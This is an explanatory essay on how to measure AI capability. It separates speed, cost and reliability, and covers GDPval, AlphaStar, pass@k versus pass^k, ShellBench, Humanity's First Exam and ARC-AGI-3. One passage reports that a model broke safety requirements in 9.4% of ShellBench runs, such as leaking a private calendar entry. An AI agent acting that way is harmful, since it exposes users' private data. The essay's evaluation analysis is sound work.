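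Suppose a model takes 20 seconds on each of 40 problems and gets 30 right. The provider then installs chips that are twice as fast. The model now takes 10 seconds per problem and gives the same 40 answers, so it still gets 30 right. Someone who applied the human equation, with $\phi_i$ set to 1, would conclude that the test-taker's speed had risen by 0.69. In Jo and Wilson's equation the whole change goes into the hardware term:

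$$\beta_{\text{chips}} = \log 10 - \log 20 \approx -0.69$$

The model's deliberation propensity is unchanged, and so is its accuracy of 75%.

Suppose the tester had allowed only 15 seconds per problem. The model would have finished nothing and scored zero on the old chips, but it would have scored 75% on the new ones. A time limit can make a hardware upgrade look like a huge jump in mathematical ability, so a tester who wants to measure ability should set the limit well above the time the slowest problem needs, or report how many problems the model didn't finish in time.

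Latency would also have halved if the provider had kept the same chips and lowered the reasoning effort, so that the model wrote 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem instead of 2,000. Some of the answers would probably have changed, though. Counting tokens distinguishes the two cases, which timing alone can't do, so it is often better to let $T$ stand for tokens or arithmetic operations instead of seconds, as Jo and Wilson allow. Comparing the answers themselves also helps, since providers sometimes speed up a model by compressing it, and the compressed version may make different mistakes.

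### Four quantities to report

"Fast" can refer to latency or throughput, and people often use it loosely for "cheap" as well. These quantities can change separately.

| Quantity | Typical unit | What can change it while every answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Seconds per task | Faster chips or a less busy server |
| Throughput | Tasks per hour | More copies running in parallel |
| Computation | Tokens or arithmetic operations per task | Cutting steps that made no difference |
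| Price | Dollars per task | A discount or cheaper electricity |

The quantity to hold fixed depends on the claim. A comparison of how well two models reason would ideally give them the same amount of computation, though this is hard to do exactly because a large model uses more arithmetic per token than a small one. For a task with a deadline, latency matters most. A buyer with a fixed budget would rather know what each model achieves for the same money.

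The effort setting used in a test can change which model ranks first. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz collected early results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models in thezvi, his newsletter on AI. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its "max" effort setting, but one setting lower it tied with its rivals at 62. OpenAI's charts mostly showed similar top scores for the two companies' models, with OpenAI's reaching any given score at a much lower price, but Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI had picked the charts. One could therefore defend either "Fable 5.2 is the best model" or "Fable 5.2 is no better than its rivals", depending on how much computation one allowed.

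Price also matters when comparing models from the same company. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% at $0.50 a task, and the cheaper Sol scored 85.8% at $0.13. On the older ARC-AGI-1, Astra scored 98.5% at $0.17 and Sol scored 97.5% at $0.06. Paying nearly three times as much for one extra percentage point may be sensible if a wrong answer is expensive, but few people would guess from the prices that the scores were so close.

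### More time can change the order

People and AI systems also differ in how much they gain from extra time. *RE-Bench* (2024), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research tasks and compared their scores at several time budgets. The agents scored higher with little time, but the experts overtook them as the budget grew.

The same AI agents beat experts on research engineering tasks under the shortest time budget and lost to them on the same tasks under the longest, so testing only one budget could have led to either conclusion about which was better. One plausible reason is that a person starts by reading the instructions and the code, and by then an agent may already have tried several solutions. The agent's advantage shrinks if its later attempts are much like its earlier ones.

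An hour is also a different resource for an agent than for a human expert. The agent can spend it on one long attempt or many short ones, and its hourly cost has little to do with the expert's wage. A chart of scores against hours should therefore come with a chart of scores against dollars.

The agents of 2024 are long out of date, and experts might overtake current ones much later or never. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found the same general pattern, with models doing best against experts on tasks that take a person under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The study varied the length of the task rather than the time allowed, so it doesn't repeat METR's experiment. METR later made task length its main measure, which it calls a time horizon.

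### How 90 times faster became 1.12 times faster

GDPval is a collection of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks resemble real assignments. They often come with reference files and may call for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

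An expert took 404 minutes on average to complete one of these tasks, at a cost of $361 in wages. OpenAI calculated that GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. Patwardhan and colleagues call these ratios naive because they compare the time and cost of producing work regardless of its quality. GPT-4o, an older model, did even better on these ratios, at 327 times faster and 5,172 times cheaper, but graders preferred its work to the expert's only 12.5% of the time.

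The researchers then estimated what would happen if a professional used the model at work. In their simplest scenario, the professional asks the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task again by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$E[T_1] = M + R + (1-w)\,H$$

$M$ is the model's time, $R$ the time for review, $H$ the expert's time for the task, and $w$ the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work. Review took 109 minutes on average. For GPT-5, $M$ was about 4.5 minutes and $w$ was 39%, so the expected time is roughly

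$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

An expert working alone needs 404 minutes, and an expert using GPT-5 is about 1.12 times as fast. In another scenario, the expert keeps asking for new versions before giving up.

| Model | Share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work | Speed-up, model alone | Speed-up with one try, review and redoing | Speed-up with repeated tries |
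|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The order of the models reverses. GPT-4o produced work the fastest but was the only model that would have slowed the expert down. GPT-5's cost advantage also shrank, from 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times with one try and 1.63 times with repeated tries.

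The formula also shows that a faster model would help little. If GPT-5 had answered instantly, the speed-up with one try would have risen only from 1.12 to 1.14. If it had won 60% of the comparisons at its actual speed, the speed-up would have been about 1.5. Even a model that always won couldn't exceed a speed-up of about 3.7 while someone spent 109 minutes checking each piece of work. To get near 90, the firm would have to check much faster or stop checking.

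The estimates are rough, and some of their assumptions put the model at a disadvantage. They assume that the professional discards every losing version, although graders who re-examined GPT-5's losing work most often rated it "acceptable but subpar". The formula for repeated tries also ignores that people get better at prompting and faster at reviewing. The estimates include no time for reviewing the human expert's work, which a supervisor would often check too.

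Other assumptions favour the model. Each task came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them down. The cost figures don't include catastrophic mistakes, which graders found in roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing work. The experts also estimated their own times, though other professionals checked the estimates.

Newer models would presumably win more often and save more time. But anyone who claims that a model does professional work 90 times faster than an expert should still specify whether the model is producing a file or finishing a job that the expert would approve.

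### How fast may a StarCraft program click?

In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat two professional StarCraft II players, each by five games to nil. StarCraft II is a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time, so it rewards good planning and speed, which players measure in actions per minute.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the wins that January, reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and 678 for Dario "TLO" Wünsch. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, the company clarified that TLO's use of rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

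Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked the recordings to see what the actions were. In the second game against MaNa, MaNa's peak rate over five seconds was 615 actions per minute, compared with AlphaStar's 495. But he reached it early in the game, while switching back and forth between his workers and a building without giving any orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when nearly every action mattered.

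Korzekwa then looked at 15 recordings of matches between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat, but their peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350, and he couldn't confirm that anyone had exceeded 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and its lowest peak in a win against MaNa was just under 500. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a summary of a critique by Aleksi Pietikäinen, gives bursts of over 1,000, probably because people count actions in different ways. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he found this harder to prove than DeepMind's critics assumed.

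AlphaStar played under a speed limit of 50 actions in any five seconds, or 600 per minute. That rate seems human compared with professionals' overall peaks, but those peaks include pointless key presses. AlphaStar could save its allowance for the moments that mattered. It also had access to the whole visible map at once, while a human player has to move a camera around.

DeepMind tightened both conditions for a second round of tests later in 2019. AlphaStar now had to use a camera and could take at most 22actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that it played anonymously on the game's public server, reached the top league and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019) quotes TLO as finding its play "very fair".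 He wasn't a neutral judge, because he had helped to set the limits and was a co-author of the paper, but he had lost to the earlier version and knew what had been unfair about it.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaStar under different caps on its speed of action, in a simplified setting, and rated them against a set of test programs. The rating was 1,540 with the normal cap and almost the same (1,536) with half of it, but cutting the cap to a tenth lowered the rating to 1,145. Doubling the normal cap also lowered the rating, to 1,411, possibly because the program then practised fine control of its units at the expense of varied strategies. So the final AlphaStar probably didn't owe its rating to fast clicking. These results don't settle what happened in the December matches, because the opponents in the experiment were programs, and a burst of perfect clicking may do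 more damage to a human.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than DeepMind's first one. AlphaStar was better than nearly all ranked players under limits that professionals accepted, but Korzekwa estimated from early public matches that it would not have been the favourite in a rematch with TLO. We can't attribute the whole difference to speed, because the camera, the maps and the training had also changed.

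### Is speed itself an ability?

Korzekwa thought the interesting question was whether AI could make better decisions than people, since everyone already knew computers were fast. A former semi-professional player, replying to the LessWrong copy of the article, thought this misunderstood the game. He argued that skill at StarCraft is the ability to work out very quickly which actions to take. A professional immediately sees the move that a weak player needs seconds to find, so taking away the speed takes away much of the skill.

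He is right about StarCraft, but his argument covers only one kind of speed. Finding the right move quickly is different from carrying it out with 50 perfect clicks. A human player might find the right move as well as AlphaStar does and still lose because AlphaStar carries it out better.

The same disagreement appears in attempts to define general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into ten components, following a well-known theory of human abilities, and gives each a weight of 10%. One component is speed at simple mental tasks, such as reading, copying text, basic arithmetic and reacting to a signal. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 3 of the 10 points for speed, but GPT-4 got 27 out of 100 overall and GPT-5 got 57.

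Hendrycks and colleagues include speed because they define AGI as matching a well-educated adult, and psychologists count speed among an adult's abilities. An assistant that took a week to read a page would hardly match one. But a person's speed is fairly stable because they can't replace their brain with a faster one, while a provider can move a model to faster hardware overnight. Better chips might therefore earn GPT-5 some of its seven missing points without changing any of its answers. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and actuators, and it's hard to see why they should treat the quality of its processors differently.

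Google DeepMind's framework measures speed separately from its ten faculties. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) accept that speed is partly cognitive, because a good strategy or useful knowledge can shorten the work. But they don't treat it as a faculty because it also depends on hardware and the network. They still want evaluators to record speed on every kind of task, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours.

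Reporting speed and ability separately seems better for capability claims, because a reader can combine two scores but can't recover them from one total. A total of 57 could belong to a quick system with poor reasoning or a slow one with good reasoning, and these would suit very different jobs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction for machines far beyond human level in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A *speed superintelligence* could do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A *quality superintelligence* would be at least as fast as a human and vastly better at thinking. Giving a system's slower rival more time can show which kind of advantage the system has. If the rival catches up, the difference was mostly speed, but if it levels off while still behind, the system can do something the rival can't do even with extra time. This is the same method as Thurstone's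 power test, and it works on ordinary models too.

### When being fast is part of being competent

Some tasks have a deadline built in. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which must spot a hazard in time to do something about it. For a task with deadline $d$, the success rate is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{answer right and } T \le d)$$

Suppose a car has half a second to decide whether to brake. A system that is right 99% of the time but always takes two seconds never succeeds, while one that is right 95% of the time and takes a tenth of a second succeeds 95% of the time. Faster chips could make the more accurate system the better one. In this case the upgrade would add a capability, but that capability would belong to the model and the chips together, so the claim should name both.

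Speed can also turn into competence when a computer can check the answers. Suppose a program finds a valid proof once in every 1,000 attempts, and proof-checking software reliably rejects the rest. The program would need about six weeks on average to find a proof at an hour per attempt, but only about 17 minutes at a second per attempt. The failed attempts would matter little to a mathematician who wanted the proof.

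This depends heavily on the check. If the only way to check an attempt is to have an expert review it for 109 minutes, as in GDPval, then 1,000 attempts would take over 1,800 hours of an expert's time, however quickly the computer produced them. A cheap but imperfect check can be worse, because it gives false confidence. If it wrongly accepted 1% of the bad attempts, then 1,000 attempts would yield about ten bad answers for each good one. Running the program ten times as fast would produce the same mixture ten times as quickly. (How to report success after many attempts is a question of its own.)

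When a task has no deadline and there is no reliable check on the output, speed is convenient and may save money, but it isn't evidence of greater ability. A lawyer will read the employment-law memo line by line. She cares little whether the draft took ten seconds or ten minutes, and would gladly wait the ten minutes for one that didn't miss the controlling case.

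## Counting attempts: success once and success every time

A student gets one attempt at an exam question, but a model that answers in seconds for a few cents can make fifty. If the tester counts a question as solved when any of the fifty answers is right, the score will rise even though the model hasn't changed. A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right on each attempt at each question scores about 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten and over 99% with fifty.

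Whether the higher score is misleading depends on the use. One success in fifty tries is enough for a thief opening a safe, but not for a pharmacist filling prescriptions.

### Two measures and how to estimate them

Suppose a system has the same chance $p$ of solving a task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. With one attempt, both equal $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the gap between them widens as $k$ grows. For a task with $p = 0.9$, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%.

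Testers don't know $p$, so they have to estimate these chances from $n$ recorded attempts, of which $c$ succeeded. They could put $c/n$ into the formulas in place of $p$, but with few attempts this tends to make pass@k too low and pass^k too high. The standard estimator of pass@k avoids this by counting the ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts and finding the share of picks that contain no success:

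$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a model solved a task in 3 of 10 attempts. There are 120 ways to pick three of those attempts, and 35 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. The simple formula, with a success rate of 0.3, gives 66%. For $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the matching estimate of pass^k is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, so the estimate of pass^3 here is 1/120.

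Testers need at least $k$ attempts at each task. They must also compute the estimate for each task and then average the estimates, because putting the average success rate across tasks into the formulas can give very wrong answers.

### What three scores reveal about GPT-6 Astra

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks in November 2026. The tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for four friends from a folder of 180 messy files, were derived from more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three effort levels and in up to five harnesses, for a total of 53,100 runs.

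OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average. It passed 62.5% of single attempts. It succeeded at least once in three attempts 75.1% of the time and succeeded all three times 48.8% of the time. If every task had $p = 0.625$, the last two figures would have been

$$1 - 0.375^3 = 94.7\%, \qquad 0.625^3 = 24.4\%$$

The three published scores determine how the successes were distributed. Astra failed all three attempts in 24.9% of the sets and passed all three in 48.8%, so the other 26.3% had mixed results. Only one split of these mixed sets into those with one success and those with two gives the overall average of 62.5%.

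| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | If every task had $p = 0.625$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Nearly three quarters of the sets were all successes or all failures. Astra almost always solves some of the tasks and almost never solves others, and the 62.5% average doesn't show which are which. The harness and effort level also varied between sets, but Astra's averages differed much less across those settings than its results did across sets, so most of the difference between sets probably comes from the tasks.

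For a user, the result of one attempt is therefore a strong clue to the result of the next. The table implies that after Astra succeeds at a task, a second attempt also succeeds about 86% of the time, but after a failure that falls to about 23%, well below the usual 62.5%.

The 24.4% figure is also the chance that Astra would complete three different tasks, picked at random, with one attempt at each. If someone gives an assistant the same job every week, the relevant figure is pass^k for that job, but for a varied list it is the average success rate raised to the power of the number of tasks, which is much lower.

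Pass^k can also change which model looks better. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed slightly more single attempts than Claude Opus 5.5 (47.4% against 47.0%), but Opus passed all three attempts more often (29.4% against 26.0%).

Readers can't always tell which measure a headline score uses. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of interpreting scientific images, models tried each of 161 tasks three times. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a published score of 64%. It got all three answers right on 103 tasks, which is also 64%, so the score is apparently pass^3. A reader who took it for a single-attempt score would underrate the model.

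Some of the inconsistency in ShellBench comes from the grading. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it judge 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. A model that submitted identical work three times could therefore have received mixed grades. This noise raises pass@3 and lowers pass^3.

The definition of success matters even more on some tasks. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement, and the restaurant task required the answer to name the files behind its decision. Across all the models, 522 of 531 attempts (98%) picked the right restaurant, but only 152 (29%) passed, mostly because the others left out a source. Someone who only wanted to know where to eat would have counted all 522 as successes.

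### What a success costs

If a system charges the same for every attempt, the average cost of a success is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{pass@1}}$$

Koc and colleagues estimated the cost of each attempt from the tokens it used and the providers' list prices. The last column below adds a hypothetical $2 per attempt for a person to check it, which pays for four minutes' work at $30 an hour.

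| Model | Cost per attempt | Attempts passed | Cost per success | Cost per success with a $2 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.10 | 62.5% | $1.76 | $4.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.83 | 61.9% | $1.34 | $4.57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.19 | 61.4% | $0.31 | $3.57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.014 | 18.8% | $0.07 | $10.71 |

Luna is by far the cheapest without the check but the most expensive with it, because someone has to review about five attempts to find one good one. As in GDPval's estimates for professional work, the cost of reviewing can matter far more than the price of the model.

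Koc and colleagues calculate that 100 attempts with Astra would cost about $91 more than 100 with Sol and produce about one more success. Sol was also the judge, which may have biased the results in Sol's favour. Cost also depends heavily on the harness. Astra cost $0.60 per attempt in the harness Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, or $0.92 and $3.11 per success.

A cheap model can also succeed more often than an expensive one if it gets more attempts. Sol passed 61.4% of single attempts and all three attempts 45.8% of the time, so it succeeded at least once in at least 69% of the sets of three, even if all its other successes came in pairs. Three attempts with Sol cost $0.57, while one with Astra costs $1.10 and succeeds 62.5% of the time. Sol would therefore do better at about half the price, provided that the user could tell which of its three answers was right. Luna's successes are also cheap,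 but the same arithmetic shows that it succeeded at least once in at most 39% of its sets, so three tries were not enough for most of the tasks.

Cost per success also hides the rising price of solving the harder tasks. Suppose a user gives Astra 100 tasks and retries each failure up to twice. The first attempts cost $110 and solve about 62 tasks, or $1.76 each. The retries take about 66 more attempts, cost $73 and solve only 12 or 13 more tasks, which is nearly $6 each. (This assumes that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones and that the user can spot a failure for free.)

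### Humanity's First Exam

ShellBench's tasks are fiddly, and most people would make mistakes on some of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions that a person would expect a model to get right every time. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

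The researchers, who work at Google, began with popular social-media posts about silly mistakes by new models. They collected 500 trial prompts and sorted them into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. They then wrote new "seed" prompts for each skill and ran each seed four times on each of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They kept a seed only if at least one of those answers was wrong. The seed also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd.

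The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of closely related prompts built from one seed, so the exam tests whether a model can repeat a success on the same question and on slight variations of it. (Variations are also a way to test transfer.)

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts. On families of related prompts, all five scored 100% when one success was enough, but they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related prompts. The gap between these two scores was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models and 80.1 points for the least consistent. In a selection of 12 models, every model scored at least 98.5% when one success was enough, but the lowest score for consistent success was 18.6%.

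Some gap is unavoidable unless a model is perfect. A system with a 97% chance on each of four independent questions gets all four right only 89% of the time. But the 100% scores show that the top models' failures differed from Astra's on ShellBench. Astra failed about a quarter of its sets of three completely, whereas the top models on this exam had at least some success with every family. A retry would probably fix many of these mistakes if someone noticed them, but noticing a wrong count of mugs without steam requires counting them oneself.

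Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks, plausibly because a model that has miscounted the mugs is still reasoning from the wrong number.

Extra reasoning had uneven effects on ShellBench too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19.1 points on single attempts between its lowest and highest effort levels, but the three leading models gained only 2.9 to 4.2 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1. Raising the effort setting is therefore worth trying when a model scores poorly, but a buyer can't assume it will make a good model dependable.

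### Choosing questions that models had already failed

Kelly and colleagues kept only seeds that at least one model had got wrong, because questions that every model already answers correctly can't show where models still fail. But this selection was bound to turn up failures, which limits what the scores mean.

The filter was fairly mild because it kept a seed if even one of 20 answers was wrong, with five models answering four times each. If every model had a 95% chance of answering a seed correctly, at least one answer would still be wrong 64% of the time. At 99%, this would happen 18% of the time, so a question that models nearly always got right could still enter the exam.

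Texas A&M (2026) describes a much harsher filter in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. Its creators removed a question if any of the leading models they tried could answer it. Partly because of this filter, GPT-4o then scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. Models released later reached 40% to 50%.

Even a mild filter changes the mix of questions. People ask models many simple questions that the models always get right, and the exam leaves those out. An average of 85.8% therefore doesn't mean that the best models fail one simple request in seven. The filter also widens the gap between success once and success every time, because it removes questions that a model never gets wrong, where the two measures are equal.

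Comparisons between companies also need care. The filter used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and questions were picked partly because those models got them wrong. The test may therefore be easier for a model with unusual weaknesses than for one that shares the weaknesses of any of those five.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses a distinction from software engineering between testing to discover faults and testing to assess reliability. A tester looking for faults should test where they are likely, but one assessing reliability should use a representative sample of what a particular group of users will ask, even though this may turn up fewer new faults.

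Humanity's First Exam is mainly a search for faults, and it is good evidence that leading models still get some elementary questions wrong on one attempt and right on another. A firm would have to sample its customers' requests, including the routine ones, and run each several times to find out how often a model will fail on them.

### Which measure suits which use

One success is enough when someone can easily check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Proof-checking software does this for mathematics, and a thorough set of tests nearly does it for code. In these cases, pass@k is the right measure, with $k$ set to the number of attempts the user can make. It also suits evaluations of misuse risk, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

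A language model used as the checker makes mistakes of its own, and *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends estimating two error rates for it. The false-acceptance rate $a$ is the share of bad answers it accepts, and the false-rejection rate $r$ is the share of good answers it rejects. The share of accepted answers that are actually right is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)\,a}$$

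In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 40 of 100 block-stacking problems. If a checker wrongly rejected 10% of valid plans and wrongly accepted 10% of invalid ones, 86% of the plans it accepted would be valid. On harder problems, where only 5% of the plans were valid ($p = 0.05$), that share would fall to 32%.

When errors go unnoticed, every attempt must succeed. Suppose an assistant enters the same kind of invoice 20 times before anyone looks at the accounts. If it is right 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 entries are correct is only 82%. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to be right 99.7% of the time. $k$ should therefore match the number of attempts the system makes between checks.

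Few benchmarks run enough attempts to support a claim of reliability. A system with a 70% chance of solving a task will pass three attempts in a row about a third of the time, so three passes are weak evidence that it is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester would need about 300 successes with no failures.

Many jobs fall between needing one success and needing success every time. A lawyer who reads every draft needs more than one good memo in 20, but she doesn't need all 20 to be perfect. The single-attempt success rate matters most to her, along with how long she spends reviewing each draft and how easily she can spot the bad ones.

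Retrying also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. A wrong proof does none, but an assistant with access to email may have sent a private calendar entry to a clinic before it retries. On ShellBench, Astra broke at least one safety requirement in 9.4% of its runs, although some of these failures were only omissions. Three attempts at a task would include at least one such failure between 9% and 28% of the time, depending on how much the failures cluster on the same tasks. Pass@3 would still count the three attempts as a success if the first leaked the calendar entry and a later one passed.

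## Testing how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks: ARC-AGI-3

A system that passes the same task fifty times in a row is reliable at that task, but this doesn't show how well it would handle an unfamiliar one. Chess programs made the difference clear. In the 1970s, many researchers assumed that a machine would need planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning to play chess well, because people do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without most of these abilities, and its methods were useful only for similar board games.

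In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, generalized from such cases: developers who know a task in advance can make a program skilled at it by writing in the solution or by training it on more data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game with a good move for each, and handle any new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough storage, it would play that game very well but be useless at every other game.

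OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of practice. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days reliable ways to win. It played a version of the game restricted to 16 of the more than 100 characters.

### A definition based on learning

Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition has four parts. The *scope* is the range of tasks considered. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far a good solution to a task goes beyond what the training covered. *Priors* are the information about the task that the system starts with, and *experience* is the new and relevant information it receives while learning.

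To put numbers on these, he uses $H(s)$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces $s$. $H(s \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it gets $x$ for free. Let $S$ be the shortest adequate solution to a task, $A_0$ the system before training, and $R$ the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. Then

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid R, A_0)}{H(S)}, \qquad P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A_0)}{H(S)}$$

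$P$ is the share of the solution that the system's prior knowledge supplies. $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, is the share that neither its prior knowledge nor the training solution supplies. Experience, $E$, adds up how much each new observation could have told the system about the rest of the solution. The intelligence of the system over the scope is then

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[\, \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

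$T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value placed on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of $C$.

Suppose a newcomer and a veteran both master a new game, and everything outside the fraction equals 1. The newcomer starts with little relevant knowledge ($P = 0.1$) and needs a fair amount of play ($E = 0.5$), and most of the solution is new to it ($GD = 0.6$), so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1. The veteran has practised on hundreds of similar games ($P = 0.8$), so it needs very little play ($E = 0.1$), but little of the solution is new to it ($GD = 0.1$). It scores 0.1/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. By Chollet's definition, the veteran showed a ninth of the newcomer's intelligence, although it needed only a fifth as much play to learn the game.

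Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests and accepts that other definitions of intelligence may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Whether or not intelligence is more than efficient learning, a claim that a system can handle unfamiliar tasks needs to be tested on unfamiliar tasks.

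### Games without instructions

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded, released a harder version in 2025 and an interactive one, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, explained why it didn't use a well-known game. He argued that a model playing Pokémon may be recalling what it read about the game in training, and testers can't tell that apart from learning during play.

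The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter.

To limit the value of prior knowledge, the designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures. The games rely on ideas nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that things fall or bounce. The designers also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This check is a rough, practical version of Chollet's measure of how much one solution helps with another.

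ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and another 55 for its own competition. The private games are harder, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen the game before. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each qualifying game, and an ordinary person might well fail many of them.

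The score for a level depends on the number of moves:

$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth a third of the total. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished, so a model that gets stuck on the fifth level gets at most 67%, however efficiently it played the first four.

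### Moves, minutes and dollars

An action is a move that affects the game. Reasoning and tool calls don't count. The score therefore measures *action efficiency*, or how little experience of a game a system needs to win it. It doesn't measure how long the system took or what it cost.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes action efficiency as a single number that stands in for time, computation, data and risk. It is a good proxy for data and risk, since each move reveals something about the game and may lose a life, but a poor one for time and computation, because thinking between moves doesn't count against the score. Chollet's 2019 paper listed time and computation as separate kinds of efficiency that one could add to its definition of intelligence.

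Counting moves stops programs from winning by trial and error. A preview competition in 2025 ranked entries by levels completed and used the action count only to break ties, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). A program could take up to 96,000 steps in one game. The two best entries both explored as many moves as they could to find a winning combination by chance, and the winner scored 12.58%. Under the present rules, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, by which point finishing the level would earn at most 4%.

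### Twelve scores for one model

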